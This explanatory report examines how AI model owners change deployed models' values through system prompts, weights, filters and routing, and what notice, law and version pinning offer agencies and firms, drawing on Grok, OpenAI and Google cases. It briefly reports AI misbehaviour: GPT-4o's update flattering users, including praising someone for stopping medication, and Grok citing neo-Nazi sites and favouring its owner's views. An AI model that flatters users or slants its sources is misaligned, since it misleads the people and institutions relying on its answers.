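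A value change could reach an agency through its market research. Suppose a model's owner tells it to distrust sources critical of a certain company, much as the February 2025 instruction did with sources critical of Musk and Trump. An analyst asks the model to compare suppliers, and it returns a competent summary that leaves out some of the complaints about that company. The analyst checks the summary's facts, finds no errors, and sends it to the contracting officer, who has no reason to think about the model. Grok's owner has a conflict of interest here because it belongs to SpaceX, a large Pentagon contractor, but there is no evidence that Grok favours SpaceX in this work.

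Restoring the old model doesn't fix documents staff have already written with the changed one. Grok on GenAI.mil offers persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" that store an office's know-how. A playbook written during those 16 hours would keep the changed model's slant until somebody rewrote it.

A chatbot's error nearly led the military to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to a letter to Trump from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026). An intelligence report alleged that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, but its author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered this while the military was preparing the interception. A change in a model's values could affect decisions by the same route, and it would be harder to catch than this error because a slanted choice of sources may contain no false statement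 for officials to check.

The letter is mainly about Trump's own use of Grok. At an Oval Office meeting in December 2025, he reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the operation. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined that decision. Such evidence would be very hard to find, since Trump may have heard the same from his advisers. The Democrats argue that federal law requires the White House to preserve its official prompts and the answers. These records would help trace a value change if they included the date and the model's version.

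With internal tools, the institution and whoever signed the document bear the legal and reputational consequences, and the model's owner may never learn that its edit affected the document. A court reviewing a contract award would examine the agency's reasons and is unlikely to accept "the model drafted it" as one of them.

### An agent that acts

If the agency in the invented example used an AI agent to process applications, the 267 altered answers could become actions. The agent might classify some applicants as ineligible, or ask some for documents that others don't have to provide.

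An agent's mistakes also build on each other, because the agent reads its earlier steps before choosing the next one. A wrong classification at the start affects the letter it sends, the record it updates and the reminder it schedules. Other systems then use that record as if it were correct. A chatbot user can check a strange answer with somebody else, but a rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved.

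The applicant is harmed first, going without the benefit until the agency corrects the decision. The agency then has to find the affected cases, reopen them and answer any appeals. A firm would probably have to honour the contracts its agent had made, or pay to get out of them. Either could try to recover the money from the model's owner, but the result would depend on its contract with the owner.

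### The warnings, and what the agencies replied

Advocacy groups objected to Grok before GSA made its deal. In an August 2025 letter, Public Citizen (2025), a consumer rights organisation, asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for agencies' use of AI, to block Grok across the government. FedScoop reported that Color of Change, a racial justice group, co-led the letter and that more than two dozen other groups signed it. The letter cited ideological bias, erratic behaviour and tolerance for hate speech. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* also pointed out that nobody had published the evaluation of Grok that OMB's own rules require. This procedural objection is the most useful one, and readers can agree with it whatever they think of Grok's politics.

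GSA signed the agreement four weeks later. The coalition wrote again in October, in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). It then published evidence that Grok was citing neo-Nazi and white-nationalist websites as credible sources. Public Citizen said it had received no response from OMB, but that claim deserves some caution because its source is a repost on a cryptocurrency site, *Group Asks Federal Agency to Halt Use of Elon Musk’s Grok AI*.

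Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has focused on the Pentagon. In September 2025 her office published her questions about its $200 million contract with xAI. In March 2026, after reports that xAI's Grok would also run on classified systems, she warned that it could leak secrets or "be manipulated based on biased or inaccurate data" and asked for a copy of the agreement (*Warren demands Hegseth share information about xAI’s access to classified networks*, 2026). In July she wrote again about the AI agreements for classified networks that the Pentagon had announced on 1 May.

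The Pentagon's most visible reply was to launch Grok on GenAI.mil. When Vincent asked about the launch, an official said the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Such an architecture would help the Pentagon leave a supplier whose model had gone wrong, but it wouldn't help anyone discover the problem.

Critics have no clear public example of an owner's value change harming an agency or firm that had built on the model. This is some, but not strong, evidence that the harm is rare or small. An institution that received slanted answers for a day would probably blame ordinary unreliability, if it noticed them. One that did work out the cause would have little reason to announce it.

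### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-documented accidental value change happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon found that the updated model praised almost anything they told it. In one widely shared screenshot, it congratulated someone for coming off their medication. OpenAI added a corrective instruction to the system prompt on the night of 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

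OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). While training the update, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the existing one that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

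Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a flattering model, and no politics were involved. The change was in the model's weights, so the prompt edit could only soften it. For several days, a firm whose staff asked ChatGPT to criticise their business plans would have got encouragement instead. OpenAI also sold developers access to an alias that pointed to the version used in ChatGPT, so some products built on the API may have started flattering their customers. A firm that judged its chatbot by customer ratings might have recorded the change as an improvement.

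A government that buys a model may also press the owner to change it. GSA drafted contract terms that would require "unbiased" AI and let the government test for it with its own benchmarks. The privacy group EPIC and its partners warned that because the draft didn't define neutrality, developers might alter their models to suit whichever administration was in office. Those changes could then reach the developers' other customers. The Pentagon, by contrast, has complained about Anthropic's refusal to drop its conditions against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

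### Many institutions on one model

When agencies share a model, a harmful change to it affects all of them at once. In another invented example, 50 agencies each have a 2% chance per year of a harmful change in their model. If they use 50 unrelated models, about one agency a year has a problem, and the other 49 can lend it staff or compare its answers with their own. If they all use the same model, each agency's risk is still 2% a year, but all 50 have the problem on the same day, about once every 50 years.

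A shared failure is also harder to recognise. An agency that suspects its chatbot is wrong might put the same question to another agency's chatbot. If both run on the same model, the matching answers will look like confirmation. The public has the same difficulty when checking an answer against a second source without knowing that it uses the same model.

Real failures will rarely be as uniform as in the example. An edit to one product's prompt affects only that product's customers, and even a change in the weights will affect agencies to different degrees, depending on their instructions, filters and model versions.

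The government has avoided relying on one owner. GSA said it kept its AI deals short to stop any one model from dominating, Fortune reported, although Grok's deal was the longest. GenAI.mil now offers three companies' models, and America.gov uses two. With two models, a change to one may reach only some visitors. But either owner could make a change, and the fault is harder to trace when only some visitors get strange answers, as Lotz and her colleagues found.

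America.gov could reduce that variety. Trump's executive order gives OMB 90 days from the launch to tell agencies how to connect their services to the site, Stan reported. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except IRS tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Many applicants could then reach an agency through Gemini or Grok, even if the agency had carefully chosen its own model or decided against using one.

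## Notice of changes

In the invented example, the benefits agency's chatbot gave about 267 people an altered answer, and the agency did not know which answers had changed. If the model's owner had sent a dated notice, staff would have known which answers to reread, and perhaps what to look for. Sending one takes the owner little work, since it presumably keeps some record of its own edits.

A useful notice includes the layer that changed, the reason, the expected effect on answers, test results from before and after, and the effective date. The layer matters because an edit to a chat product's prompt may never reach API customers, while new weights probably will. The reason and expected effect suggest which questions to test. The test results help the customer decide whether to run its own tests, and the effective date, ideally with a time, marks where to start checking its records.

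xAI's message of 15 July 2025 about Grok 4 came fairly close. As Willison quotes it, xAI described the searches for Musk's opinions, said it had adjusted the prompts in response, and put the new wording on GitHub. In place of test results, it promised to keep monitoring. Nothing in the message told API customers whether they had the same problem or would get the fix.

### Before, after, or on a public page

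That message gave notice after the change, which lets a customer repair the damage but not avoid it. Notice before a change lets the customer test the new version, warn staff or postpone a sensitive job. If the owner instead posts changes in a public record, customers have to check it themselves.

Model owners rarely give advance notice of a change in behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave ChatGPT users between two weeks and three months' warning before OpenAI retired several models in 2026, but changes to models that stay in service usually get an entry as the rollout begins. On 22 January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was editing a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The entry described the expected effect but included no test results, and users had no time to prepare.

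Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts going back to July 2024, but they are all on one long page, which makes it hard to see what changed between versions. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes using an AI coding tool to split the page into dated files that anyone can compare. An agency could script this for almost nothing, but somebody would still need to read the results. The published prompts are also for the Claude apps and don't apply to the API.

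### xAI's prompt repository

xAI's repository did cover the API for a time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists its contents as of November 2025. They included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the account on X, and also the prefixes that xAI injected into requests to Grok models served through the API. An API customer could easily have missed those prefixes, because SpaceXAI's one-line description of the repository mentions only the chat assistant and the account on X.

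The repository was probably never complete, even apart from the retired instructions behind the July failure. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was leaking the prompts for characters such as a "crazy conspiracist". The institute's inventory includes no such characters, so xAI had probably left their prompts out of the repository.

The bigger failure was that the published text went out of date. The institute credited xAI with regular publication in November 2025, the same month the updates stopped. An API customer who looked up the prefix in September 2026 would have found text older than Grok 4.6. An abandoned record is in one respect worse than none, because someone who sees no recent edits may conclude that nothing has changed.

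### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

OpenAI keeps two logs, and an API customer needs both. The release notes describe behaviour, mostly for ChatGPT users, while the *Changelog* is for developers. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI announced in the release notes that GPT-5.2 Instant would become "more measured and grounded in tone" in ChatGPT and the API. In that day's changelog, it reported only that the alias `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` now pointed to the model ChatGPT was using.

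Sometimes neither log describes how a model has changed. OpenAI moved another alias, `chat-latest`, to newer models on 24 June and 6 August 2026, and the release notes have no entry for either date. Developers using that alias could learn only that their model had changed. OpenAI recommends a named model for production work, so these developers had some warning.

Other entries are better. In February 2026, OpenAI told API customers in the changelog that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster and that its weights had not changed, which is what a worried customer would want to know. In October 2025, it said in the release notes that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress better, with guidance from mental health experts, and that ChatGPT would now route some sensitive conversations to that model. OpenAI said the model handled them "just as well" as its slower reasoning model,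 but gave no figures.

Even a seemingly harmless addition to a customer's requests can cause trouble. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, last active in February 2026, a user complains that the company injects a date into the prompt and that this "breaks evaluations".

Anthropic gives more detail about its chat prompts than OpenAI or Google. It also publishes a long constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and a system card for each major model. A system card reports the owner's tests at release, so it is the most likely place to find before-and-after figures. But owners write these cards for new models, and rarely for an edited prompt or a new filter.

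Google publishes the least about its models' values. It provides model cards and API release notes, but the Future of Life Institute found "no transparency" on its system prompts. Its nearest equivalent to a constitution is a much shorter set of policy guidelines for the Gemini app. America.gov runs on Gemini and Grok, and neither Google nor xAI is among the companies that disclose the most.

### OpenAI's new Model Spec

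On 29 October 2026 OpenAI announced a change in the values it wants its models to have. It reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also added guidance on using context, changed some default behaviours, and retired most of its detailed rules on style.

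A customer using GPT that day learned what OpenAI was aiming for, but very little about the model answering its requests. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Newsroom America's account doesn't link the new text to any version of GPT or give a date when models would start following it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the text usually aims zero to three months ahead of the models. The new behaviour could therefore have arrived before the announcement, or as late as the end of January 2027.

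The summary also left out a change that matters to anyone running an agent. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI had "expanded guidance on controlling and communicating side effects". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had also demoted that principle from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which an explicit instruction can override. Mowshowitz relays an AI model's view that the demotion makes no practical difference, since users could already do as much, and judges the new Spec similar to the old one overall. Even so, a benefits agency whose agent updates applicants' records would want to know about the demotion, and would have had to read the Spec's changelog to learn of it.

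OpenAI also said in an earlier post that it would no longer write about every update, and that people could follow changes on the Spec's website. The release notes list some changes, including an August 2026 clarification of how models should handle false premises, which appeared along with "a few other small changes". That clarification is significant for a public chatbot, because many of the questions people ask about elections and vaccines contain false premises.

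A customer that notices a new refusal can still check it against the Spec, and has a much stronger complaint if OpenAI didn't intend the refusal. OpenAI also promises in the Spec never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in "first-party deployments like ChatGPT". An instruction like the one that shielded Musk and Trump in February 2025 would break that promise, but the promise as worded doesn't cover the API.

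### What the law requires

| Rule | Who must act | Who gets the information | Must customers hear about a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Organisations building AI systems on the model; regulators on request | Indirectly, through documents the provider must keep current |
| US budget office memo, December 2025 | Federal agencies, through their contracts | The agency buying the model | Only if the agency asks for it |
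| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The public; the state, for serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The public; the state, for serious incidents | No |

The EU's rule comes closest to a duty to customers. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give organisations that build AI systems on those models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and providers must keep that documentation up to date. The rule would normally cover an agency that builds its own chatbot on a model's API, but generally not one that only uses a finished product.

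The required contents are mostly technical, such as the model's architecture, its input formats and where its training data came from. They don't expressly include the system prompt or the topics the model refuses. The law also doesn't require the provider to alert anyone when it revises the documents. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to answer further questions from these customers within 14 days, but a customer has to suspect a change before it can ask about one. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

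In the United States, federal agencies can ask for more. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out how they must apply President Trump's order against "woke AI". Every request for bids on a language model must ask for the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way to report biased outputs. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system prompts, the kinds of output the filters block, and anything a reseller has added. According to the memo, public-facing models may need this extra scrutiny.

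These questions mostly apply at the time of purchase. A footnote says agencies should "consider requiring" updated disclosures when the vendor later adds new features or components, but an agency that doesn't require them has still complied. The memo also warns that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn depends on whether the model's developer will cooperate.

The order's neutrality principle also contains a disclosure rule. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. Read literally, this rule would forbid a hidden instruction to protect a politician from criticism but might allow the same instruction if it were published. Publishing prompts would then help a vendor comply, but it wouldn't make the model's answers less slanted.

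A Lawfare article criticises the memo for letting vendors assess themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The second criticism is slightly overstated, because agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. But GSA signed its Grok deal before the memo, so the new terms might not apply to it until renewal. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

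GSA's proposed contract clause would require vendors to monitor their models for bias but not to disclose trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A vendor might well argue that its system prompt is a trade secret. GSA also asked for comments on whether the clause addresses changes that could "covertly affect" the government's data, outputs or decisions. That concern is warranted, but GSA raised it only about models under foreign ownership or control.

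The two state laws have a different purpose. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, which would be useful to customers if the change were big enough to require one. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Even an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the May edit to Grok's prompt would not have qualified.

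RAISE follows the same approach with a 72-hour deadline, and Crowell & Moring reports that New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce it in November 2026. The company frameworks reflect these priorities. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), for example, covers cyberattacks, loss of control, and the misuse of highly manipulative models to cause large-scale harm. A model that starts treating certain newspapers as unreliable would be hard to fit under any of these categories.

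### The case against telling customers everything

Customers may stop reading notices if they get too many. OpenAI's changelog has 13 entries for May 2026, on subjects such as spending alerts and lists of approved internet addresses. Two of them reported a new model behind `chat-latest`, and a busy developer could easily have skipped both. Owners could reduce the problem by letting customers subscribe only to notices of value changes in the models they use.

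Requiring notice only of value changes would let the owner decide what counts as one. In its October update, OpenAI removed the Spec's "love humanity" and "be curious" sections as part of retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. It would be safer for owners to notify customers of every change to the prompts, filters or weights that serve them, and to say how important they think each change is. Some customers would get more notices than they wanted. Notices of xAI's five edits in ten days in July 2025 would have been tiresome, but customers could have seen from them that xAI was improvising.

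A second objection is that detailed notices help attackers. If an owner explains how its filter recognises questions about biological weapons, somebody will use the explanation to get round it. This is a good reason to keep the filter's workings secret, but not the fact that the owner has added a topic to it. The memo asks agencies to limit themselves to about this level of detail, the type of output the filters restrict. Anthropic has kept up its archive of prompts for more than two years, which suggests that it finds the risk tolerable.

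The need for urgent fixes is the strongest argument against requiring advance notice. Few people would have wanted xAI to wait 30 days before switching off an account that was praising Hitler, and OpenAI was right to edit ChatGPT's prompt without delay to counter an update that made it flatter users. Owners can instead give notice of emergency changes within a day of making them. They have far less excuse for not giving advance notice of retraining, because they usually know ahead of time when they will swap in the new weights.

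### Changes nobody announces

Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review process and was unlikely to notify customers. In July, xAI couldn't have told customers that its update had attached the retired instructions, because it didn't know. An owner that secretly slants a model won't announce it either. A legal duty to give notice might deter some owners, but only if someone outside the company could detect violations.

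According to OpenAI's notes, on 10 January 2026 the company reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, Extended, which gives the model longer to think than the other two. It restored Extended and disclosed the error on 4 February, 25 days later. The error did not affect the model's values, but an accidental edit to a refusal rule could go unnoticed in the same way.

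An owner that honestly announces every change can still describe only the effects it knows about. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of its answers. It withdrew the update within a week because its monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A customer with full notice of the update would have known to check the length of answers, but not to look for a rise in content flags.

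## Version pinning and what it leaves open

Version pinning lets customers postpone a change to their model rather than only receive notice of it. The customer's software requests a snapshot by its exact name and should keep getting that version until the customer switches or the owner retires it. Pinning usually takes one line of code, and Google recommends a specific stable model for most production apps.

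### How a name leads to a model

Every API request includes a model's name. The owner's system looks up which version the name refers to and sends the request to machines running that version. If the name is an alias, the owner can switch it to a different version. The customer's next request then goes to a different model, and the customer's software reports no problem because the request still works. If the name is a snapshot, the owner promises not to change which version it refers to. A customer who pins a version this way still relies on the owner to keep that promise, because the lookup happens on the owner's computers.

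Some aliases move often and others hardly at all. OpenAI moved `chat-latest` again on 24 November 2026 and says it will keep updating it regularly. But a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows `gpt-4o` pointing to a snapshot from August 2024, although OpenAI released a newer one in November of that year.

xAI offers both kinds of name. A bare model name generally stands for the latest stable version, and one ending in `-latest` for the newest version of all. A name ending in a date refers to a single release, which xAI says "will not be updated". It recommends the aliases to most users because they bring new features automatically. That's fine for a hobby project, but a benefits agency would get the new version's refusals and opinions automatically too.

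Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. In 2025, Google's *Gemini models* listed `gemini-2.0-flash-001` as a fixed version and `gemini-2.0-flash` as the name that followed the latest one. Google's current example of a stable name, `gemini-3.5-flash`, has no number at the end, and Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". Most of the older models in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* have dates in their names, but newer ones such as `claude-opus-5-5` do not. Anthropic also defines a legacy model as one that "will no longer receive updates", but doesn't say what an update to a current model might involve.

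### Notice and retirement

Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones. Owners differ widely in how much warning they give. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026. Seven weeks later it gave customers 14 days' notice that another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, would take over their requests, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects Google's announcements. Cloud hosts such as Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure have their own rules.

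| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Varies; two months for an image model in 2026 | The successor answers, at its own price |
| OpenAI | At least six months; three for specialised variants; perhaps two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Google's Gemini API | Varies; 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | Often the successor answers; sometimes they fail |
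| Google Cloud (first half of 2026) | Date announced once the next stable version is out; no new access in the last month | They typically fail |
| Microsoft Azure | At least 60 days, and no retirement within a year of launch | They fail |

OpenAI has not always kept to its own minimum notice period. On 14 October 2026, it gave 92 days' notice that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave neither reason alongside the dates. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown comes "without required notice". Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had put GPT-5.1 on the same list with the full six months' notice.

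A snapshot's last day also depends on which company the customer gets it from. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gave customers of Oracle's cloud until 15 August 2026 to leave Grok 4, three months after xAI had retired it from its own API. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, however, lists automatic upgrades from GPT-4o on Microsoft Azure's standard deployments starting on 9 March 2026, ten months before OpenAI's own shutdown date. Platforms built on a model can also move their customers before the developer retires it. Retell AI (2026), a platform for building phone agents, scheduled its customers' move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer Gemini for 25 May, although Google went on serving the old model to existing users until 1 December.

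### Names that outlived their models

According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, requests for `grok-4-0709`, the dated name for Grok 4, would go to Grok 4.3 from noon Pacific time on 15 May 2026. Grok 4.3 would answer them at low reasoning effort, which means that it works only briefly on a problem before replying. xAI presented this as a convenience, since customers would not have to change their code. A customer that had used the dated name, as xAI advised for "workflows that demand consistency", therefore got a different model at a different price without doing anything. xAI documented the switch, but customers who missed the guide might have first learned of it from their bill.

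The retirement is awkward for federal agencies because xAI took both models in GSA's 42-cent deal off its API about ten months before the deal ends. It is unclear whether the agencies lost access at the same time.

On 6 May 2025, Google pointed the dated preview name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` at a newer version, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* told developers that "no action is required". On 26 June, it redirected both versions to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice*, one developer wrote that the May version had been excellent at security tasks and that its successor was "totally broken" for them. In another, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer noticed worse answers and asked whether Google had "silently redirected" the name. A reply confirmed the redirect, which Google had announced three weeks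 ahead, though this customer evidently hadn't seen the announcement. These complaints show that the new model was worse for some people who had chosen the old one, but not that it was worse overall.

By October 2026 Google was redirecting stable names as well. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of December. By 8 October, 56 days later, Google was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It redirected `gemini-3.5-flash`, its own example of a stable name, at the same time. On 18 September, Google said that its 2.5 models "are not deprecated". It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days later, and from 1 December sent requests for that model to 3.8 Flash, which belongs to a cheaper line of models.

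Redirecting a retired model's name to another model avoids an outage, which matters to someone claiming a benefit on the day of the retirement. But an outage is obvious within minutes, while a redirected chatbot can give differently slanted answers for weeks before anyone investigates. For a service that makes or influences decisions about people, a failed request is probably safer than a redirected one, provided staff have a backup ready. Both of America.gov's suppliers redirect old names, though the government may have separate arrangements with them.

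Customers can sometimes detect a redirect by checking the model name returned with the answer. When xAI redirected an image model on 2 November 2026, replies through one of its interfaces included the name of the model that had produced them, according to the company's *Release Notes*, which use the name SpaceXSI. A customer's software could compare that name with the one it requested and stop if they differ. This check takes almost no effort, but it catches only the redirects that the owner's system discloses.

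### What can still change beneath a snapshot

| Layer | Does the pin fix it? | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, by the owner's promise | The owner redirects or retires the name |
| Owner's system prompt | No clear promise | The owner edits the text it adds to requests |
| Input and output filters | No clear promise | A topic becomes forbidden overnight |
| Routing | Only in part | Some requests go to another model |
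| Serving software | No clear promise | Bugs, new default settings, different rounding of the weights |
| Customer's system prompt | The customer controls it | A colleague edits it |
| Retrieved material | No | Anyone with access to a source page rewrites it |

Even the promise about weights, which is the clearest, can conflict with fixing a fault. After Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, xAI promised to fix the model itself, but it is unclear whether it put the fix into the release behind `grok-4-0709` or saved it for later versions. Changing that release would have broken xAI's promise not to update the name. Waiting for later versions could have left customers who had pinned the name with the fault until May 2026.

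The owner's prompt is a bigger gap. xAI's promise about dated model names doesn't mention the prefix that xAI has added to some API requests, so the company could put a new instruction there without changing the model's name or weights.

Serving software runs the model and returns its answers. The bugs that degraded Claude in 2025 were in this layer, so pinning Claude Sonnet 4 would not have protected a customer from them. Default settings can also change. On 28 August 2026, SpaceXSI changed the default quality of one image model from medium to automatic, which at the time meant low for new images. It told customers who needed consistent quality to specify the setting themselves. This is also good advice for text models, since the owner can choose any setting the customer leaves blank.

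Owners can also remove settings. In its October 2026 API version, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which some customers had lowered to make answers more repeatable. It recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead.

The model that answers a request can change even when the name a customer asks for stays the same. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. There are good reasons for this, since a model skilled at hacking needs limits. But a customer that asks for `claude-fable-5` has fixed only which model answers the requests that pass the safeguards. Anthropic could make the safeguards stricter and send more requests to the weaker model without retiring or renaming anything. The customer would then see changes on some subjects but not others, much as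 if somebody had altered the model's values.

Customers can test for such hidden changes by comparing a model's answers over time, but pinning a version does not alert them to the changes.

### Sixty days with Claude Opus 4.5

Suppose the chatbot of the invented benefits agency runs on Claude Opus 4.5. On Monday 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire this model on Friday 22 January 2027 and recommended Opus 5.5 as the replacement. That is 60 days, but a US federal agency has only 40 working days in that time, because four public holidays fall within it. The agency might divide them like this:

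| Dates | Working days | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 23–27 November | 4 | Find every use of the old model and set up the new one |
| 30 November–18 December | 15 | Send the same questions to both and compare the answers |
| 21 December–8 January | 13 | Repair the prompts and test again |
| 11–15 January | 5 | Get approval from security, legal and programme staff |
| 19–21 January | 3 | Move the public across while the old model still works |

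The last row is the worst part of this plan. If the new model has a fault that only the public's questions reveal, staff have three days to find it before they can no longer return to the old model. If approval takes three weeks instead of one, the agency has either three days left for repairs or no time to run the new model with the old one in reserve.

Google's 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon allows 10 working days. On the same plan, the agency would still have been comparing answers when Google switched the model.

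The agency doesn't have to wait for the notice. Opus 5.5 was already available in November. For each current model, Anthropic publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire the model. For Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027. OpenAI's API has a field for a model's shutdown date, which the customer's software can check every morning. In some cases, OpenAI will sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep a model running after other customers have lost access.

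### Running the model oneself

The strongest form of pinning is to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on the institution's own machines. The developer then can't point the model's name to a different version, add a prompt, tighten a filter or switch the model off. The institution can also check that the weights haven't changed since last year by computing a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that will differ if even one bit has changed. An institution that rents access to Claude or Gemini can't make this check because it never has the files.

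Renting an open-weight model from a host gives a customer much weaker protection than running its own copy. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists two of OpenAI's open-weight models for removal, after which customers' requests to them would fail. DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice before it retires a model. The customer can at least take the same weights to another host or run them itself, which isn't possible with Claude Opus 4.5.

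The larger of OpenAI's two models has about 120 billion weights. The memory needed just to hold them is

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \text{number of weights} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

A model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it needs several of the specialised processors that run AI models. Rounded to 4 bits, the weights take up 60 gigabytes and can fit on one large processor, but rounding shifts the model's scores slightly and can change some answers. An institution that runs its own model can choose the rounding once, test it and keep it.

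Staff are likely to be a greater burden than hardware. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. They have to secure the machines, update the serving software, and write the filters that a commercial owner would have supplied. Updating the serving software can also change the model's answers, so the institution has to test its own changes much as it would test xAI's.

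Self-hosting also means using a less capable model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best rented ones, and a frozen model falls further behind with every new release. This may hardly matter for a chatbot that explains benefit rules from official pages, but it is harder to accept for an agent that works through complicated cases.

Self-hosting prevents someone else from changing a model's values later, but it keeps the values the developer trained into the model and does not show that they were acceptable. A model trained to avoid the subject of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre will still avoid it on the institution's own servers. The institution can add a corrective prompt or fine-tune the model, with the usual risk of side effects, but someone must then decide what the right values are.

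### The case against pinning

Pinning GPT-4o had both benefits and drawbacks. Developers who had pinned the November 2024 snapshot should have avoided the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, but they also missed later improvements. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with 15 days' notice, but made no change to the API. Fortune (2026) reported that the newer GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails to detect possible health concerns and to discourage the kind of relationships that some users had formed with GPT-4o. A counselling service that pinned the old snapshot could keep running without those guardrails until January 2027.

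Security has the same problem. Attackers keep finding new ways to make a model ignore its instructions, and owners train later versions to resist them, but a snapshot's weights stay as vulnerable as they were at release. The owner can still block some attacks with a filter, because a pin doesn't freeze the layers around the model, and changes to those layers sometimes keep an old model safe to use. A customer that demanded a complete freeze would lose this protection.

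Pinning also lets changes accumulate until the customer upgrades. Anthropic released four other Opus models between 4.5 and 5.5, so a customer that moves from 4.5 to 5.5 only when 4.5 is retired gets the changes from five releases at once. If the new model refuses more questions about disability payments, staff can't tell which release introduced the refusals or what Anthropic was trying to fix. They may also have to fix several unrelated problems by the same deadline.

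A pin is best used as a short delay. The customer runs each successor alongside the old version, switches when satisfied, and then pins the new one. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. An institution worried about values should also compare what the models refuse and which sources they choose.

Testing a new model on old queries costs little in computing but takes staff time. If the agency sends it 1,000 old queries, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, the computing costs $6 at Grok 4.7's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Reading the old and new answers side by side, at two minutes a pair, takes about 33 hours. Staff can reduce this time by having another model pick out the pairs that differ most, though that model's own values may affect which pairs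 it picks.

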